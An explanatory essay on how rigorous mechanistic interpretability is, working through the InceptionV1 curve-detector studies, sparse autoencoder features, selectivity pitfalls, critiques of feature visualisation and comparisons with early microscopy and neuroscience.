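# How rigorous is the analysis of neurons and circuits in neural networks?

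## Neurons, circuits and three standards of rigour

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, and nobody writes down how the finished network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this work into taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

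Some researchers analyse networks by hand, one neuron or small group of neurons at a time. They study the inputs that activate a neuron and the weights that connect it to its neighbours, then publish a description, such as that a neuron detects curves or that a group of neurons builds up a representation of a dog's head. Critics doubt that a collection of such cases amounts to evidence. Whether they are right depends on what a description claims, which is often less clear than it seems, and on what kind of test it has passed.

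### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

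Take an invented case with three neurons. Neuron E responds to floppy ears, neuron W responds to cat whiskers, and both feed neuron D:

D = ReLU(2E − 3W − 0.5)

A photograph with clear ears and no whiskers might give E = 1.5 and W = 0, so D = 2.5. A faint trace of whiskers, W = 0.5, lowers D to 1.0. At W = 1 the sum is −0.5, so D does not activate. The weight of +2 is therefore excitatory and the weight of −3 inhibitory. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read the weights of a real image network in the same way in *Zoom In*. The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that D is a dog neuron that whiskers suppress is only as strong as the evidence that E tracks ears and W tracks whiskers.

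### Two networks

Much of the evidence comes from two networks, both old and small by present standards. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that assigns each photograph to one of a thousand categories, many of them dog breeds. The introduction to the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, gives its size as around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through. The network is convolutional, meaning that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations, one per position.

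GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their results to it. Researchers studying a part of GPT-2 small may therefore be studying an attention head rather than a neuron.

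### The working vocabulary

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or text in Arabic script. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature.

Networks often represent a concept with a *direction* rather than a single neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of the activations in a layer, such as 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

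A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Superposition* is one proposed explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe: the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Four neurons can hold six features if each feature activates a different pair, and each neuron then responds to three unrelated features. The scheme works only if features seldom occur together. For example, all four neurons fire when the feature on neurons 1 and 2 occurs with the feature on 3 and 4. They also all fire when the feature on 1 and 3 occurs with the feature on 2 and 4, so the firing pattern doesn't reveal which two features are present. However, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, work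 through a toy case in which training favours a polysemantic neuron without superposition.

A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network, made of neurons or other components and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a computation. The circuits that Olah and colleagues examine often have fewer than a dozen features. The three neurons above would form a very small circuit.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

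x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of item i on that input. Training penalises two things, the error of the approximation and the total of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 items. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, went up to about 34 million items on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Both groups call the items "features", which takes for granted that each one corresponds to something the network represents.

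*Ablation* replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or another neutral value to see how the output changes. Researchers also measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and scoring how well the circuit performs alone, and its completeness by ablating the circuit and scoring how well the rest of the network performs.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind on grammar in language models such as GPT-2. The researchers gave a neuron the activation it would have had if the subject of the sentence were plural, and measured how much the model's prediction of the verb changed.

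### Four claims in one sentence

"This is a dog neuron" can mean any of the following.

1. It fires on dogs: when a dog is in the picture, the neuron is usually active.
2. It fires only on dogs: when the neuron is active, a dog is usually in the picture.
3. It is built from dog parts: neurons for snouts, fur and ears excite it.
4. Later layers use it to recognise dogs: a change in its activation changes the network's output about dogs.

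People who study a neuron usually begin with the images that activate it most strongly. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading these images can be. In AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, the 60 images that most activated one neuron included 59 Monarch butterflies, which made it a Monarch detector by a criterion in use at the time. But the full collection held 1,241 Monarchs. Only about 5% of them activated the neuron as strongly as the top 60 images did, and 72 produced an activation of exactly zero. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also many other images. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs.

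That last figure sounds worse than it is, because Monarchs made up fewer than two in a thousand of the roughly 721,000 images. A neuron that fired on every Monarch and on just one in a hundred of the other images would still be wrong more than five times out of six when it fired. Still, a neuron that fires on a category may not fire only on that category, and one that fires only on a category may miss most of its members. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), consider a neuron that responds to ten pictures of cats and to nothing else. One standard index of selectivity gives it a perfect 1, even though it misses nearly every cat.

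Bricken and colleagues tested separately whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature responds only to Arabic script and whether it responds to all of it. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% when the feature is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. The feature also misses some Arabic text, including instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead.

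Even perfect scores on both counts would not show how the neuron does it. In a collection of images where every dog wears a collar and no other animal does, a neuron that detects collars would fire on all the dogs and nothing else. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve detectors*, found a milder case in InceptionV1. Many of the images that most strongly activate one of its curve neurons show clocks, and someone who saw only those images might well have called it a clock neuron. They think part of the disagreement over such neurons comes from people having different claims in mind, so they argue separately that curves, rather than something correlated with them, cause the neuron to fire, that it responds to many sorts of curve, and that it has no meaningful second function.

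A neuron's incoming weights are direct evidence of how it is constructed. Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head neuron back through several layers and found one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either. But weights alone do not establish when a neuron fires, because that also depends on its bias. If the bias in the invented example is changed from −0.5 to −5, D keeps the same excitatory weight from the ear neuron but stays silent at the ear activation of 1.5 that made it fire before.

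A neuron may respond reliably to dogs even if nothing downstream depends on it. Bricken and colleagues point out that even outgoing weights can mislead, because a component may be active only where other components have already made the outputs it favours extremely unlikely. So they also ablated their Arabic-script feature, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both association and use for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They sampled from the best-scored descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written of these neurons. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired. Activation patching found no evidence that the model used these neurons for the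 concepts described.

A neuron that a network uses to detect one thing may also respond to others. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car neuron whose signal the next layer spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Those neurons can help the network recognise dogs and still fire on cars. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats what activates a neuron and what the neuron does to the output as different problems, which may need different descriptions of the same neuron. That seems right, and it means that a one-line label such as "dog neuron" usually implies more than its author has tested.

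### Quantitative, reproducible, verifiable

Once it is clear which claim someone is making, three standards are useful for judging how well they have established it. People who call interpretability "unrigorous" may have any of these standards in mind.

A finding is *quantitative* if it has a measured size and a measured error. For example, an analyst might show a neuron 500 photographs of dogs and report that it fires on 83% of them, give or take three percentage points. If a colleague repeats the test with photographs from another source, mostly of puppies indoors instead of adult dogs in parks, and gets 41%, the finding is quantitative but not reproducible. The three-point margin accounted for sampling error within one collection but not for differences between collections.

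Such measurements also require someone to decide whether a concept is present. That is easy enough for dogs, and for Arabic script, which can be identified by its characters. For more abstract features, Templeton and colleagues concede that it is difficult to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a text. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), so any errors in its ratings add to the error in the measurement.

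A finding is *reproducible* if another analyst, dataset or setting gives the same result. Suppose five laboratories examine one neuron, each with its own photographs, and all conclude that it detects dogs. Their agreement has some value, but all five collections came from the internet, where dogs tend to appear with collars, so all five laboratories could have mistaken a collar detector for a dog detector. The neuron's role came from training and not from a designer, so there is no known correct answer to check the finding against. The finding is reproducible but, as things stand, not verifiable.

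A finding is *verifiable* if someone can check it against a known answer or a proof. Researchers have a known answer when they built the network themselves, or trained it so that they know what it computes. They can also prove a claim if it is small enough. For example, the invented neuron D never fires when the whisker activation W is at least as large as the ear activation E. If W ≥ E, then 2E − 3W − 0.5 is at most −E − 0.5, which is negative because activations after ReLU cannot fall below zero. This result holds for every possible photograph, but it is not quantitative, because nobody has measured how often real photographs meet the condition or how much of the network's recognition of dogs depends on it.

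Olah and colleagues appeal to something close to verifiability when they defend the study of circuits. They argue that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when somebody edits its weights, and that for small enough circuits such statements become questions of mathematical reasoning. Because these predictions can fail, they test an account of a circuit, but less strongly than comparing it with a known answer would, since two different accounts may predict the same result for the edit being tried. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the behaviour of the whole model.

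## Examining a neuron and its connections by hand

Researchers examined ten neurons in InceptionV1 by hand as thoroughly as they could. The neurons are in an early layer, 3b, and each responds to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. *Curve detectors* gives three reasons why they make a good test case. Researchers already agree that networks contain edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Anyone can draw curves as needed for a test. The neurons are also so few layers from the pixels that a person can follow every connection back to the input.

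Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four are based on what makes a neuron fire and three on its weights. None is specific to curves, so the same arguments can be used for other neurons, although some then take much more work.

### What makes the neuron fire

The first argument uses *feature visualisation*, a way of generating an image to suit a neuron. The researcher starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. One step is

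x ← x + η∇a(x)

where x is the image, a(x) is the activation, ∇a(x) lists the effect of each pixel and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many steps the image makes the neuron fire very strongly. For the neurons in 3b the result is always an image of curves, even when the researchers add a term that rewards variety.

Photographs alone can't show whether a neuron responds to curves or to clocks, because clocks have curved rims. The generated image helps because every mark in it is there for raising the activation, so if the neuron needed a whole clock face, the image should show one. This is causal evidence about the images that excite the neuron most, but it doesn't show what the neuron responds to at ordinary levels of activation. *Curve detectors* points out that a neuron might fire weakly for untidy curves and also for a second kind of image that never appears among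 those that excite it most.

The second argument uses real photographs. Those that most strongly activate a curve detector reliably contain curves in the expected orientation. But the top images can reveal little about the rest, as the Monarch neuron in AlexNet showed, so *Curve detectors* also samples images from the whole range of activations for one neuron, 3b:379. It uses the neuron's sum before the ReLU, which shows how close a silent neuron is to firing. The average sum is about −200, and the neuron fires in 11% of cases. Images with strongly positive sums contain curves like the one in the feature visualisation. Where the sum is only just positive, the curves are too flat, tilted or otherwise defective. Sums near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative sums come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation. It would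 be odd for the activation to decline in step with the quality of the curve if the neuron detected something that merely accompanies curves.

One of the authors, Nick Cammarata, then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His four groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images. The groups separated well by activation, but he had noticed no curve in many of the images that made the neuron fire. The results also seemed to imply that the neuron fires weakly or not at all for most of the curves in the dataset.

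That second finding may be partly an artefact of labelling errors, because clear curves are rare and the neuron is usually silent. Suppose that 100,000 image patches include 100 clear curves, all of which activate the neuron, and that the labeller wrongly marks a curve in 1% of the 89,000 patches where the neuron is silent. The labels would then include 890 false curves, and the neuron would appear to miss about 90% of all curves even though it had detected every real one. The authors gave such labelling errors as their reason for not publishing a precision-recall curve, the standard graph of the share of a detector's detections that are correct against the share of targets it finds.

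They preferred to weight each case by the strength of the activation. If a neuron fires at strength 10 on 100 patches and at strength 300 on five, the five strong cases are under 5% of the firings but supply 60% of the total activation (1,500 of 2,500). This weighting makes sense if later layers respond in proportion to what they receive. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together supply 55% of the total activation.

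This leaves 45% from images that Cammarata had put in the other two groups. To find out why such images activated the neuron, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight and rendered the result as a picture. Many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves. Cammarata had found these hard to judge by eye, because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. The explanation is plausible for many of the images, but the evidence does not cover all of them. The percentage is also weakly supported, because it relies on a single labeller who was also an author. The claim that these neurons have no second function is the least secure of those made about them.

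Another weakness of matching activations to labels is that the right label may not be available. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a neuron that correlates best with cats but appears to detect whiskers pointing to the left.

For the third argument, the researchers drew their own curves so that they could vary one property at a time. The neurons fire only near the expected orientation, and they respond weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. Colour, brightness and whether the shape is filled in make little difference. The best drawings raise a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. A bare line on a plain background contains no clock, wheel or fur, so these results show that the neuron does not need any of them to fire.

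The authors also tested whether the neuron responds to any shape with edges at the right angle. They drew corners and gradually rounded them off. A corner activated the neuron when one of its two sides lined up with the preferred curve, and more strongly when both sides fitted the curve as well as straight lines can. The peak activation rose with each step towards a smooth arc. However, they could not draw every possible shape. The drawings also showed that the neuron is a fragile curve detector, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature can move its activation by several standard deviations.

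Testing a neuron only on drawn shapes can suggest the wrong label. On drawn shapes, neuron 4a:406 in the next layer looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. *Curve detectors* treats the choice between labelling this neuron as a detector of an abstract shape or of an object as a matter of judgement.

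The fourth argument concerns all ten neurons together. The researchers took photographs that activate one curve detector and rotated them. As the curve turns away from that neuron's preferred angle, its activation falls and the detector for the next orientation starts to fire. We wouldn't expect neurons that responded to unrelated things to fire in sequence like this. But rotating a photograph also rotates any short lines at right angles to the curve, such as the minute marks on a clock or the spokes of a wheel. Curve detectors respond slightly to such lines, and neurons that detected only the lines would fire in the same sequence. The evidence from rotated photographs therefore needs to be combined with evidence from the drawings, which can leave these lines out.

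Olah and colleagues write that the family of curve detectors covers the full 360 degrees. *Curve detectors* reports two large gaps, which neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found more curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed.

### Reading the weights

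The fifth argument is that a way of detecting curves can be read from the weights into a curve detector. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors and line detectors. Because the network is convolutional, a neuron in 3b receives the output of each of these detectors at several neighbouring positions. The weights from one neuron in the previous layer to one neuron in 3b form a five-by-five grid, with one excitatory or inhibitory weight for each position.

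Between an early and a later detector of the same orientation, the positive weights lie in the shape of the curve itself. An invented grid for a detector of arches might look like this:

```
  0    0    0    0    0
  0    2    3    2    0
  2    0   −1    0    2
 −1   −1    0   −1   −1
  0    0    0    0    0
```

Suppose the early detector has an activation of 1 at each of the five positions along an arch and 0 elsewhere. The weighted sum is 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11, and adding a bias of −8 gives the later neuron an activation of 3. A flat line along the second row gives a sum of at most 0 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 7, which is too small to overcome the bias. An arch one row lower gives a sum of −3, so this copy of the neuron is inactive and the copy one position down is active instead. The later neuron therefore responds when many short stretches of curve line up along a longer one.

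Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve that bends the other way inhibits the neuron at every point. When an early detector is slightly tilted, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve it matches better. A later neuron tuned to a different angle has the same pattern of weights, rotated by that angle. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit.

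The same pattern repeated at different angles is stronger evidence than any single grid of weights. People easily see shapes in small arrays of numbers, and one arch among thousands of grids could be chance. A convolutional network has to use the same weights at every position, but nothing in its design makes it use rotated copies of them, so chance is a poor explanation when the pattern appears at one angle after another. The weights also show how the neuron detects curves, which its responses alone cannot show. They would also reveal a second large source of excitation if there were one, but the authors saw no sign of any.

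The analysis leaves out each neuron's many small weights, whose role Olah and colleagues say they don't understand. Small weights can add up. If every activation is 1, 300 early neurons with a weight of 0.01 contribute as much as one with a weight of 3. The contributions of unrelated neurons will mostly cancel, but a set of early neurons that tend to fire together could form a second way of activating the neuron, and nobody would notice it by looking for large weights.

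The published grids also leave out a ReLU. Many neurons in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors, receive the previous layer through an intermediate step that compresses it into fewer channels and applies a ReLU. The grids ignore that ReLU and multiply together the weights into and out of this step. Suppose an intermediate unit computes ReLU(A − C) and feeds the later neuron with a weight of 3. Multiplied out, A has a weight of +3 and C a weight of −3. If A = 1 and C = 2, the multiplied weights give a contribution of −3, but the true contribution is 0 because the ReLU turns the negative value into 0. C can cancel A's contribution, but it cannot inhibit the neuron any further. The grids may therefore show stronger inhibition than the network can produce. The same shortcut presumably affects the pictures that revealed faint curves in Cammarata's unrelated images, since they rely on weights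 between the same two layers.

### Later layers and a rebuilt detector

The sixth argument is based on the outgoing weights. The neurons that receive strong input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals, three-dimensional curved surfaces and other shapes that involve curves, and they combine the detectors as expected. A circle neuron, for example, needs curves of different orientations in the right places around a centre. This makes it unlikely that the detectors' response to curves is an accident with no consequences. But outgoing weights alone do not show how much the network's final answer depends on the curve detectors. The argument also depends on the labels of the later neurons being right, which requires separate evidence.

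The seventh argument is that researchers who understand how the curve detectors work should be able to build some without copying the trained weights. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a set of conference slides, describes a short Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the input up to the curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares these artificial neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves, and reports that they approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

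A convincing explanation of a set of weights can easily leave out something essential, but a network rebuilt from such an explanation would not work. The reconstruction therefore shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to detect curves. It does not show that the trained network uses that mechanism and nothing else, because two different sets of weights can respond alike to the same drawings. The comparison also used only drawings of curves, so it could not reveal whether the trained neurons respond to other things too.

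Putting the hand-coded neurons into the trained network is a broader test, because they then have to handle whatever photographs contain. Olah says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that such a replacement is possible. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the project, states the result more clearly in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems. He writes that the hand-coded neurons "(mostly) recover the original performance" of the network. He warns that image models are not his speciality, and he lists as an open question how much performance a hand-coded detector can recover, for instance if it also handles colour. Recovering most of the performance supports the claim that the researchers understood the main mechanism, but neither source says how much is missing, or whether it is harmless noise in the weights or a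 small second function.

Olah and colleagues conclude from the seven arguments that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to curves in its own orientation, and that any other cause is rare or produces weaker activations. Several independent lines of evidence support the first two conclusions. The third depends heavily on the photographs and on Cammarata's labels.

### Can a feature visualisation mislead?

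*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) challenges the first argument. Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the neurons respond to ordinary photographs. For example, a neuron might respond to curves in images that look like photographs and to checkerboards in all other images. Feature visualisation starts from noise, so it may produce a checkerboard without ever reaching an image that looks like a photograph. Every pixel in the final image would still be there because it raised the activation, but it would be wrong to label the neuron a checkerboard detector when it responds to curves in photographs.

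A deliberately altered network shows only that such a failure is possible, since networks are not normally trained to mislead people who inspect them. But Geirhos and colleagues also report that unaltered networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images, so it is unsafe to assume that a neuron responds to the same things in both. People who use the method had already limited their claims for it. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* compares a neuron's feature visualisation to a variable name in a computer program, which identifies the variable without capturing everything it does. A misleading visualisation, like a misleading variable name, can cause people to misunderstand what they are examining.

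The graded responses to photographs, the drawn curves and the rotated photographs would still support the case for curve detectors without feature visualisation, since none of them needs a generated image to test the neuron. Cammarata did use feature visualisation to decide which orientation counted as correct when he labelled images, but the drawings establish that orientation independently. The explanation for the supposedly unrelated images does depend on feature visualisation, because the pictures that revealed faint curves in them were feature visualisations made for a combination of neurons in the previous layer. Without those pictures, the 45% of activation from outside the two curve groups is harder to reconcile with the claim that the neuron detects curves.

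Arguments from weights are only as reliable as the labels of the neighbouring neurons. Positive weights arranged in an arch are informative only if the neuron at the other end detects short curves. There is separate evidence for the early curve detectors, because *Curve detectors* also tested them with synthetic curves and found that they behave much like the later ones, except that they respond weakly to curves pointing the opposite way. There is less evidence for the labels of the later neurons for spirals and curved surfaces, so the argument from how those neurons use the curve detectors is weaker.

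Doubts about feature visualisation weaken the reconstruction least, because its weights start from the input and the test compares activations on drawings. A wrong label along the way would not make a faulty detector work. Feature visualisation probably helped the researchers find the mechanism, but a reliable test can support a hypothesis even if the method that suggested it was unreliable.

### Dog heads, cars and cats

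Deeper in the network, test images are difficult to draw. Neuron 4b:409, for example, fires for photographs of dogs' heads. Olah asks how one could tell that it is not detecting just snouts, or a texture of fur found only on heads, and he answers with the feature visualisation, which shows snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head. A researcher could check this with a three-dimensional model of a dog. Olah and colleagues suggest doing so for a similar neuron, but they admit that such tests take a lot of effort for complex features. They consider a feature visualisation together with photographs quite a strong argument already. The evidence for a dog-head detector depends much more on this combination than the evidence for curve detectors does, so the objection by Geirhos and colleagues matters more here.

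In the dog-head circuit, which spans four layers, the left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other at every step until they join. In the simplest version of a neuron where they join, with l and r as the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place,

D = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

If exactly one of l and r is 1, then D = 1. If both are 1, both terms are zero, so D = 0. The neuron therefore responds to either direction alone but not to an image that seems to contain both. The real circuit behaves only somewhat like this, since its inhibition may be less exact. Olah and colleagues also note that some parts of heads influence the later neurons directly rather than through either pathway.

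The weights that Olah and colleagues found for recognising dogs have a good deal of spatial structure. Neurons for a head with a neck, for example, receive excitation from a head only on the correct side. Where the pathways for the two orientations join, the regions of excitation extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point. If the network simply added up the evidence for eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear, we would expect its weights to have little spatial structure. These details are therefore evidence against that cruder method, even if the exact labels are in doubt.

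Olah also reports that when the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is better evidence that the network uses the detector than the outgoing weights are, and the effect is specific to the direction expected from the circuit. Olah does not report in the slides how many animals the network misclassified or how often removing some other neuron would do similar damage, so the result supports the account but does not measure how good it is.

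In the car circuit, the car neuron in layer 4c is excited by window detectors at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors at the bottom. The next layer then mixes its signal into the dog neurons. Because layer 4c had a neuron for cars alone, a failure to tell cars from dogs can't explain why later neurons mix them.

Olah and colleagues attribute the mixing to superposition, which would save neurons for other uses. The weights show the mixing directly but not why training produced it, and the idea that it saves neurons remains a hypothesis.

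Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues conclude that these have no subtle property in common, such as a pair of round, shiny objects side by side, that would give the neuron a single meaning. They base this on feature visualisations, which contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Their conclusion seems likely, but Geirhos and colleagues question the method. Showing the network drawings of round, shiny objects, with no cat or car, would test the conclusion more directly.

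Mixed neurons are a practical obstacle because the weight between two neurons is a single number. Suppose one neuron responds to five unrelated things and excites another that also responds to five. Any of the first five might be there to support any of the second five, so a weight of +2 applies to 25 possible connections. The network might benefit from the link between cat whiskers and cat ears, while the link between car bonnets and cat ears is a side effect that weights from other neurons cancel. An analyst cannot tell this from the +2 alone. A pure curve detector and a pure circle detector have only one connection to explain, which is why the weights of the curve circuit are readable. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to the original Circuits project.

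### What the work cost and how far it reached

*Curve detectors* reports that studying the curve family took months instead of the expected week, and estimates that a complete investigation would fill a book. The basics took far less time. The researchers understood roughly what the neurons do at first glance, and they say that a few seconds with a feature visualisation and some photographs are usually enough to identify a family's main function. Much of the extra time went into methods that other researchers can reuse. Rotated families also take less work, because understanding one member gives an analyst most of what is needed to understand the rest.

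By mid-2020 the group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 "quite well", according to Olah, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. The group cannot have studied all 3,000 as thoroughly as the curve detectors, because at a month for every ten neurons that would have taken one team 25 years. "Quite well" must usually mean something closer to the quick inspection, in which feature visualisation is one of the two main sources of evidence. The figure is also the group's assessment of its own understanding.

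Quick inspection can lead researchers to find only what they expect. The *high-low frequency detectors* are some evidence against this. These neurons respond when one side of an image patch has fine, sharp detail and the other side is smooth, as where an object in focus meets a blurred background. The researchers had not expected them and were confused at first. Olah and colleagues say that all seven arguments apply to these neurons with small changes, such as drawing patches of fine and coarse texture instead of curves. Wishful thinking is a less plausible explanation for a feature that passes such tests if nobody set out to find it.

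In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had understood in real detail had about 50,000 parameters (the weights and biases learned during training). Nanda gives the same rough figure for the curve circuit. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions of parameters, and Olah called this gap the main drawback of the approach.

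## The comparison with early microscopy and neuroscience

Defenders of this slow, case-by-case work often answer that other sciences began in much the same way. Olah and colleagues point to cell biology, which began when microscopes let people see cells, and molecular biology, which grew out of techniques such as X-ray crystallography that revealed the structure of DNA. Some researchers worry that interpretability is too qualitative for others to take it seriously as science. Olah and colleagues reply that the discovery of cells changed the world even though it was qualitative too.

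The comparison is partly convincing, but early microscopists and neuroscientists did much more than look, and some equally careful observers saw things that were not there.

### From observation to accepted fact

Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665) is a book of drawings of what he saw through a microscope. According to Olah and colleagues, the instrument had languished for around fifty years before the book appeared. One plate shows a thin slice of cork divided into tiny compartments, which Hooke named cells. Anyone with a microscope and a sharp knife could cut a slice of cork and compare it with the drawing. This is the standard example of a qualitative discovery, but Hooke also measured the cells. He counted about 60 in an eighteenth of an inch, or 1,080 to the inch, and calculated that a cubic inch of cork must contain 1,080³ of them, or more than 1.2 billion.

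Hooke did not know that all living things consist of cells. That idea became a general theory only in 1839, through Theodor Schwann. He claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form out of unstructured material, much as crystals do. The first two claims survive in modern biology, but the third was wrong. In the 1850s, Robert Remak and others observed that new cells form when old ones divide.

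Olah and colleagues tell this story to defend stating bold claims that may turn out false. They then make three: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. But Schwann's mistake also shows that seeing something clearly may reveal little about its origin. He was right that cells exist but wrong about where they come from, though he studied both questions with a microscope.

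Neuroanatomy had a similar dispute. In the late 1880s Santiago Ramón y Cajal began studying nervous tissue with a silver stain that Camillo Golgi had invented. The stain blackens only a few of the nerve cells in a slice, so each one stands out with all its branches. Cajal concluded that the nervous system consists of separate cells, while Golgi, using the same stain, concluded that the fibres merge into one continuous net. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi devoted his lecture to attacking Cajal's view. Cajal won over most anatomists by improving the stain, drawing the same arrangement in many regions and species, and taking his slides to a meeting in Berlin so that sceptics could look for themselves. Electron microscopes finally showed the gaps between nerve cells in the 1950s.

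From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the electrical activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Many of these cells fired in response to a bar or an edge at one angle. Because Hubel and Wiesel chose what the cat saw, they could vary the angle, position and width of a bar separately and find out which of them affected a cell's firing. Other laboratories repeated the recordings, including in other species. Olah and colleagues took several of their tests of curve detectors from this tradition, including the drawn stimuli.

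In 1972 Horace Barlow generalised from such recordings, proposing that what we perceive corresponds to the activity of a fairly small number of neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. He called this a neuron doctrine, borrowing the name of Cajal's theory that neurons are separate cells, and set it out as five "dogmas" so that opponents would know exactly which claims to dispute. Barlow's doctrine is the closest precedent for labelling a unit in an artificial network a "dog neuron". Unlike Cajal's theory, it never became settled fact, and neuroscientists still disagree about how much the brain relies on single cells rather than large groups of them.

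The evidence about InceptionV1 is uneven by the standards of these cases. Researchers studied the curve detectors in much the same way that Hubel and Wiesel studied their cells, but they studied few of the other neurons that way.

### The argument for qualitative research

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives an explanation of why people in a young field disagree about evidence. Kuhn used the word paradigm for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as its model. A paradigm settles what to study, which methods to use and what counts as a solution, and Kuhn called the work done under it normal science. Before it has a paradigm, a field splits into schools. Before Benjamin Franklin, for example, some people studying electricity treated attraction as the basic phenomenon while others started from repulsion or conduction, and each school found the others'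 results hard to use.

Olah and colleagues think interpretability is a field without a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense. Some researchers want benchmarks that rank methods, and others want studies of whether explanations help the people who use them. Olah and colleagues prefer the standard of natural science, in which researchers study the network like an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. Kuhn's account may well explain why researchers disagree about a finding, but it isn't evidence for the finding. It also doesn't imply that a field without a paradigm will acquire one.

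A fuller defence of qualitative work comes from Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Young sciences advance through qualitative discoveries, and reliable measurements come later.
2. Some observations have too much structure to be noise or an artefact of the instrument.
3. Interpretability is a young science of this kind.
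4. Its qualitative discoveries can therefore be rigorous, even without error bars or significance tests.

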